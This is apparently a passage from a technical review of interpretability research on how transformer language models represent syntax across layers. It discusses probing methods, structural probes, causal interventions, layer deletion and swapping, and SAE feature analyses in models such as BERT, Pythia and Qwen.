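*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer model trained on agreement sentences from a template, with other clues to the verb form removed. In three training runs, blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in one layer reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. This model therefore needs that attention to choose the verb form, but the attention head may be able to find the subject by its position because the sentences follow a template.

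*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) examines four heads in layers 2 to 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small that tend to attend from a verb to its subject. A head qualifies if it does this at least 10% more often than expected from the subject's most common position, right before the verb. This definition concerns attention at the verb, where the verb's form is already fixed. A separate test at the word before the verb would be needed to show that these heads help choose that form.

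Pythia may use the word after the subject to find it, without marking the subject itself. In "the keys to the cabinet", only "keys" has a preposition after it, so a head that attends to the preposition and takes the number stored there will usually get the number of the right noun. This would explain why detectors for prepositions and relative pronouns are in the circuits of Marks and colleagues. This method should fail more often in "the keys to the cabinet near the door", where "cabinet" also has a preposition after it.

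Alternatively, the model could use the subject detectors that Hanna and Mueller found. One of them is at layer 3 of Pythia-70m, early enough to influence the layer-5 head. This could be tested by switching off such detectors at "keys" and measuring the head's attention to that word. If the attention hardly changed, the model would have to be finding the noun some other way.

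## At which layers can probes read syntax, and does the model use it there?

If Pythia represents "keys" as the subject in "the keys to the cabinet", the residual stream at "keys" should contain some trace of this, and a probe might find it. Researchers probed language models for syntax years before they had SAEs, and most published claims about which layers contain syntax are based on probes.

To train a probe, researchers run annotated text through a model without changing its weights and save the vectors from one layer. They then train a small classifier to predict the annotations (for instance, whether each noun is a subject or an object) from those vectors, and test it on new sentences. Repeating this for every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. Most probes are linear, so they can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a vector. A high score therefore shows that a simple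 calculation can extract the property at that layer, but not that the model's later layers perform that calculation.

### Turning vectors into a parse tree

A subject-or-object probe labels one word at a time, but in 2019 Hewitt and Manning designed a probe for the structure of a whole sentence. In a dependency tree, every word except the root, usually the main verb, attaches to one other word. In "The politician signed the bill", both nouns attach to "signed" and each "the" attaches to its noun. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so it is 1 between "signed" and "bill", 2 between "politician" and "bill", and 4 between the two uses of "the".

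Hewitt and Manning's structural probe learns a matrix B. It multiplies the difference between two words' vectors, h_i and h_j, by B and takes the squared length of the result:

D_ij = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j))

Training adjusts B until these values match the tree distances d_ij as closely as possible. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, write the quantity to minimise as

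Σ_S (1/|S|²) Σ_{i,j} |d_ij − D_ij|

where S is a sentence and |S| is its number of words.

Squaring the distance lets a tree fit into ordinary space. Suppose multiplying by B places "signed" at (0, 0), "politician" at (1, 0) and "bill" at (0, 1). The squared distance between the nouns is 1 + 1 = 2, which is their tree distance, whereas the plain distance is about 1.41. The squared distance matches the tree distance for every pair of words as long as each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others.

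To rebuild the tree, researchers connect all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of true links recovered, so finding three of the four links in "The politician signed the bill" would score 75%. According to a survey by Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, the best result was 82.5%, from layer 14 of the 24-layer BERT-large. A related probe, which estimates how far each word is from the root at the top of the tree, used layer 15 to identify the root correctly in 90.1% of sentences.

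### Averages over layers

The best single layer is only one way to locate a property. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, also studied BERT-large but let each probe draw on many layers at once. Each probe receives the vectors for one or two words or phrases and predicts a label, such as the relation between them. The vector for position i is a mixture:

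h_i = γ Σ_{ℓ=−1}^{L−1} s_ℓ x_i(ℓ)

Here x_i(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, x_i(−1) is the embedding, and L is the number of layers. The probe learns the scaling factor γ and the weights s_ℓ, which add up to 1. The property's centre of gravity is the weighted average layer, Σ ℓ s_ℓ.

The other measure uses a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in the score when layer ℓ becomes available, the expected layer is

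E = Σ_{ℓ=0}^{L−1} ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ_{ℓ=0}^{L−1} Δ_ℓ

| Property | What the probe predicts | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | noun, verb and so on | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| Dependencies | the relation between two words, such as subject or object | 4.7 | 12.8 |
| Semantic roles | who did what to whom | 5.5 | 12.6 |
| Coreference | whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 8.5 | 14.8 |

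Tenney and colleagues number the first layer 1, so their published figures are all higher by 1.

The expected layers follow the order in which older language software processed text: parts of speech, then parsing, then semantic roles, then coreference. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT reproduces this pipeline, although the order often changes for individual sentences. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the expected-layer measure to how models build syntactic structure from layer to layer.

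Dependencies in BERT-large have an expected layer of 4.7, a centre of gravity of 12.8 and, with the structural probe, a best layer of 14. Most of this spread comes from the measures. A score can rise steeply in the first few layers, which keeps the expected layer low, and then keep rising slowly until layer 14. The tasks also differ a little, because Tenney and colleagues give the probe the two words to consider, while the structural probe has to find the links.

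### Does the order amount to a pipeline?

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah reached a similar conclusion in 2019 using ten probing tasks on the 12-layer BERT-base. They reported surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The table gives the layer where each probe did best.

| Their category | Tasks and best layers |
|---|---|
| Surface | sentence length (2), which words are present (3) |
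| Syntactic | depth of the parse tree (5), main phrases of the sentence (6), detecting two swapped neighbouring words (8) |
| Semantic | number of the subject (5), number of the object (6), tense (8), detecting two swapped clauses (8), detecting a replaced word (11) |

Apart from detecting a replaced word, the semantic tasks peak at the same layers as the syntactic ones. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested the predicted order of the tasks across layers with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of tasks and is 1 if all the pairs are in the predicted order and about 0 if the order is random. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The margins between layers were also tiny, with the tense probe's accuracy differing by 0.3 percentage points between layers 5 and 10.

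Part of the problem is how the tasks are categorized. A reviewer pointed out that tense and subject number are arguably grammatical properties, and Niu and colleagues agreed. Moving them to the syntactic group would leave the semantic group with mostly error-detection tasks, which reveal little about where the model represents meaning.

Niu and colleagues also object to the expected layer as a measure. Suppose a probe gains 8 points from layer 0 and 2 points from layer 20. Its expected layer is (0 × 8 + 20 × 2)/10 = 4, although layer 4 contributed nothing. In BERT-large, the largest gain for every task came in the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it came in the first. Semantic tasks have higher expected layers largely because their remaining gains are more spread out. The results fit a pipeline, but they fit equally well with several kinds of information being processed in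 parallel through all the layers.

Niu and colleagues tested how stable the layer results are with a probe that learns which layers and words to rely on for each sentence, training it from 20 random starting points. On BERT-base, τ was 0.503 for all the tasks and 0.134 for the syntactic and semantic ones alone. The layer the probe relied on varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tasks. The words it relied on varied much less. For example, the probe for subject number relied on the subject noun at almost every layer.

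Information about a single property can be spread across many layers. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found part-of-speech information in different parts of Dutch and multilingual BERT models, and suggested combining layers instead of choosing the best one.

These criticisms mostly concern the step from syntax to meaning. The same tests give better support for the step from surface properties to syntax, which is closer to the change from word detectors to syntactic features. A method without trained classifiers also supports this earlier step. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, modelled the normal distribution of each layer's vectors using about 1,000 ordinary sentences, then scored how unusual the vectors became when a sentence contained an error. In the lower layers, the scores mainly followed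 how rare a word was. Grammatical errors raised the scores at earlier layers than errors of meaning did, which by this measure is some evidence for the step from syntax to meaning too.

### Did the probe learn the property itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it could score well by memorising each word's usual label. If "chef" is nearly always a subject in the training data, the probe can learn to predict "subject" whenever the vector encodes "chef". It would then score well even at layer 0, where the vector has no information about the word's role in the sentence.

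Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this kind of learning. The random labels that Li and Subramani used to check their inflection probes are one example. If a probe scores much higher on the real task than on the control task, that suggests the real score reflects something in the model. The sentences in which Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped subject and object serve a similar purpose for grammatical roles.

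A more basic objection is that processing a sentence can't add information the sentence didn't contain, so a powerful enough probe could in principle parse it from the embeddings alone. On this view, which Niu and colleagues attribute to Pimentel and others, a rising curve shows that syntax becomes easier to extract, not that there is more of it. The argument applies to the embeddings of the whole sentence taken together. But attention adds information from other words to the vector at a single position, so a linear probe that reads only the vector at "bill" can still show when the word's context arrives there.

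### What 337 papers found

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Of these, 56 report where probes read syntax best, most often in the middle layers. Most of them describe syntax as stronger there, not as absent elsewhere.

*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu et al., 2019) reports seven measures of relations between words in BERT-large. On six of them, the scores rose from 77–87% at layer 1 to 87–96% at layer 16, then fell towards the output. The early layers therefore already do quite well.

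Of the 147 probing studies whose outcome Graichen and colleagues recorded, 85% report recovering syntax. Publication bias may explain some of this, since positive results are easier to publish. The success rate is also about the same for every kind of syntax, although models do much better on some kinds than on others in behavioural tests. This suggests that a successful probe does not necessarily mean the model handles the structure well.

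The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and languages. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in the review, and BERT with its variants for 58%. BERT's vectors can use words to the right, so a peak in its middle layers may not carry over to a left-to-right model. English is the only language in 69% of the papers. Papers also differ in where they divide "middle" from "upper" layers. Only 19% of them use interventions, so the rest can't show whether a model uses the information they found in it.

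### Averaging away the meaning

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) looked for syntax without training a classifier. They used DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and is far larger than the models in most probing studies. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To study meaning, they paired each original sentence with a paraphrase.

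Their similarity measure takes an original sentence, finds the original with the closest vector, and checks how close the partners of those two sentences are to each other. The similarity is 0 if closeness among the originals does not help predict closeness among the partners, and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match.

Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence by concatenating the vectors of its last few tokens. The similarity between sentences with the same syntax was above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging the token vectors instead, which discards their order, lowered the similarity, but it was still above 0.4 at every layer. Paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones. Syntax was thus prominent over a wider range of layers than meaning.

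They then averaged the vectors of many sentences with the same parts of speech. The meanings differ and should roughly cancel out, which leaves a vector S for the shared syntax. To remove this from the vector X of another sentence, they subtracted the part of X that points along S:

X − ((X · S)/|S|²) S

Subtracting S removed much of the similarity between sentences with the same syntax, so a good deal of the syntactic information lies along a direction that simple averaging can find. With averaged token vectors, subtracting the S of a different syntactic pattern had a smaller effect at every layer. With joined vectors, this control reduced the similarity about as much as subtracting the matching S in the middle layers, so the evidence that S is specific to one pattern is weaker there. Acevedo and colleagues leave open why the control had such a large effect.

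Removing the average for a sentence's meaning, computed from translations into six languages, hardly affected syntactic similarity. Removing the syntactic average affected the similarity of paraphrases more. Syntax and meaning are therefore partly separable, though not equally in both directions. The smaller models Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b gave similar results.

Acevedo and colleagues count two sentences as syntactically matched if their parts of speech match, which makes the broad range for syntax less surprising. A model can often get a word's part of speech from its embedding, so when the vectors are joined in order, a noun in one sentence lines up with a noun in the other before any attention is applied. High similarity in the first layers may therefore reflect grammatical categories, with grammatical roles becoming available only later. A test of roles would need sentences with the same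 parts of speech but different structures, such as "I ate the mango with a spoon" and "I liked the twist in the plot". Acevedo and colleagues note that their method treats this pair as identical.

### Removing what the probe reads

If a model uses a property, removing it should change the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests this in BERT. The method trains a linear probe to predict the property, deletes from BERT's vectors the directions that the probe relies on, and repeats with new probes until linear probes can no longer predict the property. BERT then continues from the altered vectors, and the drop in its accuracy at predicting words shows how much the deleted information mattered.

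Removing part-of-speech information from BERT hurt its predictions of masked words most around layer 2 and at the last layer. But probes could extract part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, so choosing the layer with the best probe score would have missed the importance of the early layers.

The results were quite different when the word was visible in the input. For the names of people and places, the last layers mattered most, and removing the information at layer 10 of 12 lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points. Only some of these results match the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues proposed. The contrast also shows that the layer where BERT uses a property depends on the task it is doing.

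### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If probes measure syntactic knowledge that models use, models with higher probe scores should also do better on grammar tests. Agarwal and colleagues checked this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and relatives of BERT.

The grammar test was BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence, such as "Many girls insulted themselves", and an unacceptable one, such as "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues used three probes: the structural probe, a variant of it, and a probe that predicts which word each word attaches to. They trained these on almost 40,000 parsed sentences and subtracted each word's embedding from its vectors to reduce the influence of word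 meaning. For most models, the probes worked best at a layer in the first half.

They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

grammar accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

For the structural probe, β₁ was 0.133, so a model in which the probe recovered 10 percentage points more of the links would be expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. But the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117) and explained only about 5% of the variation between models. For the probe that predicts attachments, β₁ was zero. On subject–verb agreement, which should depend on structure more than most of the test does, the slope was slightly negative and not significant for all three probes.

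Probe scores were significantly related to accuracy in only one of the 13 areas of grammar in BLiMP, agreement between words like "themselves" and the noun they refer to. The relationship appeared with two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues suspect a coincidence, because a control probe's scores also correlated with accuracy on irregular word forms. They had trained that probe to predict how similar two words are in a set of fixed word vectors, which has nothing to do with sentence structure.

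A whole-tree score includes many links that don't matter for a given sentence pair, which could hide a real connection between the probe and the model. So Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult sets and identified the link that matters most in each, such as the one from subject to verb. They then checked whether the probe found that link in the same sentences that the model got right. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time in most models. If the probe and the model were each right on 60% of sentences and had no connection, they would still match 52% of the time.

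With only 32 models, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, and BLiMP scores may vary between models for reasons unrelated to parsing. The result for individual links is harder to dismiss, and it is strong evidence against ranking models by how well a probe can parse their vectors. Models may still use syntax, because they could handle agreement with features that don't correspond to any link in a standard parse tree. The agreement circuits in Pythia, which process relative clauses and prepositional phrases in almost the same way, seem to be an example.

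### Who is leaving when John promises Mary to leave?

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared probes and behaviour on the same decisions. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who will leave (object control), while in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John (subject control). Choosing the noun nearest to "leave" gives the right answer for "told" but the wrong one for "promised".

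The test set has 48 items in English, Chinese and German, half of each type. Lu and colleagues measured three things:

- behaviour, the model's accuracy when a prompt asks who will leave or asks it to choose a paraphrase;
- readout, the accuracy when the matrix that normally produces the output scores is applied to the vectors from an earlier layer;
- probe accuracy, from linear classifiers trained on the vectors of the two nouns and the second verb.

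For readout and probes, they report the best layer.

| Model | Behaviour | Best readout | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 59% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct | 51% | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 79% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 57% | 69% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 51% | 58% | 63% |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| Gemma-4 E4B instruct | 47% | 58% | 67% |

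The order is the same in every row, apart from ties. Some of this consistency comes from the design, which compares an average over two prompt formats with the best result from many layers. Guessing on 48 items gives 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the best of several dozen attempts could easily pass 60% by luck. The higher probe scores in the Qwen models are well above what luck would likely produce.

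The gap was largest in Qwen3-0.6B instruct, which answered 25% of the subject-control questions correctly, while a probe reached 90%. However, a probe can get these items right by learning that "promised" goes with the first noun, even if the model has not identified who is leaving. To check this, Lu and colleagues trained probes without examples of a particular main verb, then tested them on that verb. For subject control, accuracy dropped sharply in all six smaller models. The 90% therefore mostly shows that the probe could recognise the verb.

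In Qwen3-14B, the probe did generalise. At layer 17 of 40, its accuracy on subject control was 96% in the ordinary test and 94% for verbs missing from its training data. This is much better evidence that the vectors contain the relation itself. The evidence that the model handles subject control worse than object control is less secure. It chose the right paraphrase for only 58% of the subject-control items, compared with 96% for object control. But when Lu and colleagues presented the two options in both orders and averaged the scores, its accuracy on subject control rose to 94%. Much of its apparent failure to use the information therefore seems to come from the order of the options. Lu and colleagues rule out an effect of order, but they base this on the 0.6B model, whose accuracy stayed at 50% after the same correction.

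They also tried two interventions. In Qwen3-0.6B instruct, they pushed the vectors along the direction the probe had found, but this never corrected a wrong answer, even at large strengths. In four models, they replaced the vectors in one sentence with those from another sentence of the same type. They measured how often this corrected a wrong answer when the model had answered the other sentence correctly, and subtracted the rate when it had answered the other sentence wrongly.

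In two base models, the effect on subject-control questions was largest at or just above the layer where the probe worked best. In two instruction-tuned models, it was largest ten layers above the probe's best layer, which for Qwen3-14B means layer 27 instead of layer 17. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information to later layers. However, they only tested layers from the probe's best layer upwards, so they could not have found an earlier peak. The effects were also moderate, at 19 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 37 for the smaller model. Still, the probe's own direction did not change any answers, which is a clear case of a probe reading information in a form that the model doesn't seem to use.

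### Why "middle" and "late" can both be right

Most probing studies find syntax in the middle layers, while Hanna and Mueller found that features become more syntactic towards the upper layers. Part of this difference comes from how layers are labelled. Layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70m are late in a six-layer model, but they begin halfway and two-thirds of the way up, which would count as the middle in many probing studies.

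Probes and feature studies also measure different things. A probe combines everything in a vector that helps to predict the label, however small, while a feature study examines what each feature responds to. In a hypothetical model, one layer might have 1,000 active word features and 50 syntactic ones, and a later layer 100 word features and 40 syntactic ones. The probe may well do better at the earlier layer, because that layer has more syntactic features. But syntactic features make up only 5% of the earlier layer's features and 29% of the later layer's, so someone who reads the features one by one will call the later layer more syntactic. Probe accuracy can therefore peak at one layer while the share of syntactic features keeps rising in later layers.

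In subject–verb agreement, a probe can read a noun's grammatical number many layers before the model uses it. In Pythia-1b, a probe on the noun would find number at the bottom of the model, while an intervention on the layer-13 head that carries it towards the verb would locate it near the top. Both results would be correct, because the probe detects number as a property of the noun and the intervention detects the later step that passes it to the rest of the sentence.

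Whole-sentence probes average over every word and every link between words, so a high score in the middle layers can hide a few hard relations that become available only later. Most links in an English sentence are short, such as the one from "the" to its noun, and a model could work these out well before it identifies the subject of a distant verb. Separate layer-by-layer scores for short and long links, measured at the position where the model makes its prediction, would be easier to compare with the model's circuits than a single score for the whole tree.

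## What happens to syntactic information in the last layers?

A language model has to end by scoring every token in its vocabulary, so its last layers are unlikely to contain a complete analysis of the sentence. Attention in every later layer can read what layer 3 writes at "bill", both from "bill" itself and from all later words. What the last layer writes there can only help predict the token after "bill", because no attention follows it. This fits the probing studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, which mostly found syntax easiest to read in the middle layers.

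### Deleting layers and swapping neighbours

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured how much each layer matters by deleting it or swapping it with an adjacent layer, without retraining the model. To delete a layer, they set its output to zero, so the residual stream passed through unchanged. They did this at every depth in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, using a million tokens of varied text.

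When a layer was deleted or two layers were swapped, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. That range can't cover every layer, because deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of every model. The models then spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though not in GPT-2. Both changes did little harm in the middle layers, where swapping two layers did less than deleting one.

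Lad and colleagues explain the damage in the lowest layers by treating the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. In Pythia, the first MLP depends only on the current token, but the first layer as a whole does not.

### From features to a prediction

These results, together with measurements on 16 models from five families, led Lad and colleagues to propose four stages.

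| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | joins word pieces and names using nearby context | attention goes mostly to the last few tokens, and interventions on the first layer do severe damage |
| Feature engineering | builds features that depend on context | probes for word meaning improve, but the next-token prediction hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | turns features into candidate next tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and the prediction narrows |
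| Residual sharpening | removes features that are no longer useful and lowers unlikely tokens | neurons that suppress particular tokens become more common than those that promote them |

None of these stages is syntactic. Subject and object detectors would presumably belong to feature engineering, but Lad and colleagues tested that stage with word meaning. They trained a probe to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences, and it did best near the middle of each model. They also used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the stream at earlier layers, and found that in the middle layers the prediction was still spread over many tokens. The models therefore had information about the word's sense before they had a definite prediction.

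Evidence for the third and fourth stages comes from the weights of individual neurons. When a neuron is active, its MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and multiplying that vector by the output matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens and leave most unchanged, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons start to appear about halfway through the layers and are most common at a relative depth of about 85%, after which suppression neurons are more common.

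In an experiment that comes close to testing grammar, Lad and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons, which were suppression neurons, did about as well as the model itself, and groups of neurons did better than any single one. The ending "-ing" depends partly on syntax, as in "was running", so information from the sentence evidently reaches these neurons. The probes don't show how much of this information is syntactic, because the topic and the preceding word also help predict the ending.

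They tested the fourth stage by running a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the upper half made the final prediction more concentrated on a few tokens. However, "sharpening" may be too narrow a name for this stage. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls it "residual calibration". Joshi et al. (2025) found that models answering multiple-choice questions adjust their confidence in the later layers, after they have settled on an answer.

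The stages are averages over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues say the boundaries are approximate and several stages may overlap in one layer. How early a prediction forms also depends on the word. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used a version of the logit lens with an extra trained mapping for each layer in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

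Determiners may be top predictions by layer 5 because they are common words, so their early appearance isn't good evidence that these models have identified by then that the grammar calls for one. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% at the end, and later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. If a model predicts "the" before it has much context, and "the" is also its final prediction, the prediction will seem to have been settled early. Gupta and colleagues got similar results when they used the last time a token rose to the top instead of the first, but a default prediction that never changes would pass that test too.

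Words that mark a particular structure can appear much later. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) tracked the token that shows a model has made the correct syntactic transformation, and found that its probability rose sharply in the last third of the network. But when the researchers removed attention heads and MLPs one at a time, that third accounted for 38% of the total effect, only a little more than an even share. Much of the computation that produces the token therefore happens in earlier layers.

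### What a swap says about order

If two middle layers can trade places, it may seem that the order from words to syntax can't matter much. Suppose the stream holds x, the lower layer adds f and the upper layer adds g. The results are:

normal order: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

swapped order: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

lower layer deleted: x + g(x)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

[g(x + f(x)) − g(x)] − [f(x + g(x)) − f(x)].

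Each bracket measures how much one layer's output changes when the other layer's output is added to its input. If neither layer depends on the other's output, both brackets are zero and the swap changes nothing, however important the two contributions are. Deleting the lower layer also removes f(x) itself, which helps to explain why deletion usually does more harm than swapping.

Tolerance of swaps is therefore evidence against a strict sequence in which each layer depends on the output of the one just below, but it doesn't show that layers 3 and 13 could be swapped. If layers 5 and 6 of Pythia-1b were swapped, the plural neurons in its agreement circuit would still act before the layer-13 head copies the number and the neurons in layers 14 and 15 turn it into verb forms. If layers 13 and 14 were swapped, the layer-14 neurons would run before the number had arrived, although those in layer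 15 would still receive it. Agreement sentences would be the right test of that swap, because damage limited to agreement would barely change an average over a million tokens of ordinary text.

Lad and colleagues also compared the outputs of the swapped layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B. In the feature-engineering range, an MLP moved one place down produced an output closer to the normal output of the layer it replaced than to its own. In the upper half, MLPs produced much the same output in their new position, and it had little in common with their neighbours' outputs. This suggests that the middle layers share a gradual process while the later MLPs are more specialised. If so, a subject feature at one middle layer may be a stage in that process rather than the product of that layer alone.

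How far these findings extend depends on the model. *No Free Swap* (2026) tests whether two layers do the same thing by replacing one with the other, and compares this with swapping them. Swapping did less damage, and the difference was largest in deep, well-trained models with rotary position encoding, so layers can do different work even when their order matters fairly little. According to *From Growing to Looping* (2026), models that run the same layers repeatedly tolerate swaps less well.

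Deleting a layer can exaggerate how much useful information it supplied. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers in many open models systematically counteract each other's contributions. If a layer mainly offsets the one before it, deleting either leaves the other's contribution without that offset, which can cause damage beyond the loss of the deleted layer's information.

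### "Follows a plural subject" and "raises 'are'"

Researchers can label a feature by the text on which it is active or by the tokens it promotes, and in the upper layers the second kind of label is often easier to find. Some features need both. The layer-14 neuron in Pythia-1b that is active after plural subjects also promotes "are", "were" and "have". Researchers would call it syntactic if they looked only at the text, but might call it a feature for a few common verbs if they looked only at the tokens.

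Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both sides for SAE features in Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, sampling 100 features from each layer. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the output matrix, after normalising it, and kept the 20 tokens with the highest scores. They then calculated

input score = share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on its list of 20

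output score = P(feature forced up) − P(normal), with P = (1 − r/V) · p

where

- p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, after the neutral opening "In my experience,";
- r is that token's rank among all possible next tokens;
- V is the size of the vocabulary.

In the lower half of both models, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the top third, output scores were high and input scores were close to zero. Both tended to be low in the layers between.

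A layer-8 feature for "primary" in the smaller model, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, shows what a high input score means. Strongly increasing its activation made the model repeat "school", as if the last word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderately increasing its activation produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. A few features scored well on both. One at layer 3 was active on forms of "have", and increasing its activation produced "I believe the answer been found so far". This feature detects the auxiliary verb and promotes a word that often follows it.

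These scores suit features tied to a few tokens, but they can misclassify grammatical features. For example, a feature might be active on "keys", "doctors" and "guards" and promote "are", "were" and "have". Its input score would be zero because the two lists share no words, even though it has a clear condition for being active. Arad and colleagues would class it as an output feature if artificially increasing its activation made "are" likely enough. The rise in output scores therefore doesn't show that syntax has disappeared from the upper layers. A subject detector that is active on hundreds of nouns and slightly promotes hundreds of verbs would score low on both measures. Many such features could explain the low scores in the middle layers, but so could features that are hard to interpret.

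### Does word order fade or change form?

When probes do worse in the last layers, the information may be gone, or the model may have encoded it in a form that the probes miss. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes identify the current token very well in the earliest layers and less well further up. Their accuracy partly recovers in later layers, then falls again near the end.

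*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) examined features that had no close counterpart among the next layer's SAE features. The next SAE might have missed them, so the researchers checked whether the part of the residual stream it failed to reconstruct still pointed in the old features' directions. They found no sign that it did, so the SAE had not just missed the features, although the model could have spread the same information over several new ones.

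Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, argue for a change of form, using Greek relative clauses. Greek marks grammatical roles with case endings and articles, so a subject can come before or after its verb. "The teacher that the student likes is leaving" has two versions, which read word for word:

- the teacher that *the student likes* leaves
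- the teacher that *likes the student* leaves

In both sentences, "the student" has the form of a subject, so the student does the liking. The 128 sentences came in pairs like this one, with the same words and the same meaning. Zacharopoulos and colleagues call subject-first order canonical, or standard.

The main model was Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek and English model with 32 layers. For each layer, the researchers took the vectors of all the tokens after "that" and reduced them to four numbers: their mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two orders from those four numbers. It performed best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the final ones. Probes trained on one layer between about 5 and 19 also worked on many other layers, which suggests that the signal keeps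 a similar form over that range.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues then trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on each earlier layer. In several consecutive early layers, the probe labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as subject-first. When they trained a separate probe for each layer, most of the weights changed sign around layer 22, so high values that had indicated one word order now indicated the other. They conclude that the late layers recode word order towards the canonical form.

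The 99.3% is much weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the same probe labelled 98.0% of the subject-first sentences as subject-first. It correctly classified 0.7% of one group and 98.0% of the other, or 49.3% overall, which is slightly worse than always answering "subject-first".

The AUROC is more informative because it depends only on how the probe ranks the sentences. It was below 0.5 in those layers, so the probe tended to rank the verb-first sentences as more canonical. But these invented variances show that a modest change in the four numbers could produce both results.

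| Order | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject first | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Verb first | 1.0 | 5.1 |

A probe trained on the late layer learns to label a sentence "subject-first" if its variance is below 5. In the early layer every sentence has a variance below 5, so the probe gives them all that label, with slightly more confidence for the verb-first ones. The difference in variance between the two kinds of sentence has changed in size and direction, but no verb-first sentence has become more like a subject-first one.

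Zacharopoulos and colleagues reject a mismatch between layers as the explanation because they expect it to cause variable errors, but in this example it causes completely regular ones. They rescaled the four numbers before training, which would remove such a shift if done separately for each layer, though the nearly uniform labels suggest that some shift remained.

The change of sign is harder to dismiss. It also appeared with 1,024 sentences and in two related Greek models, so it probably isn't an accident of one small sample. Its meaning is less clear, because each probe has only four weights, which summarise the same activations and could easily change together. The change also comes where the probes are getting worse at telling the orders apart.

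The summary may explain part of the rise and fall. Both versions contain the same tokens, so their four numbers are identical at the embeddings, before any attention. At the top of the model, each vector is used to predict the next word. For "the student likes", the next words are "student", "likes" and "leaves". For "likes the student", they are "the", "student" and "leaves". The two sets share two of three words, so summaries of the whole clause could converge even if the vectors at individual words still differed sharply. Probes at single positions would show whether those vectors differ.

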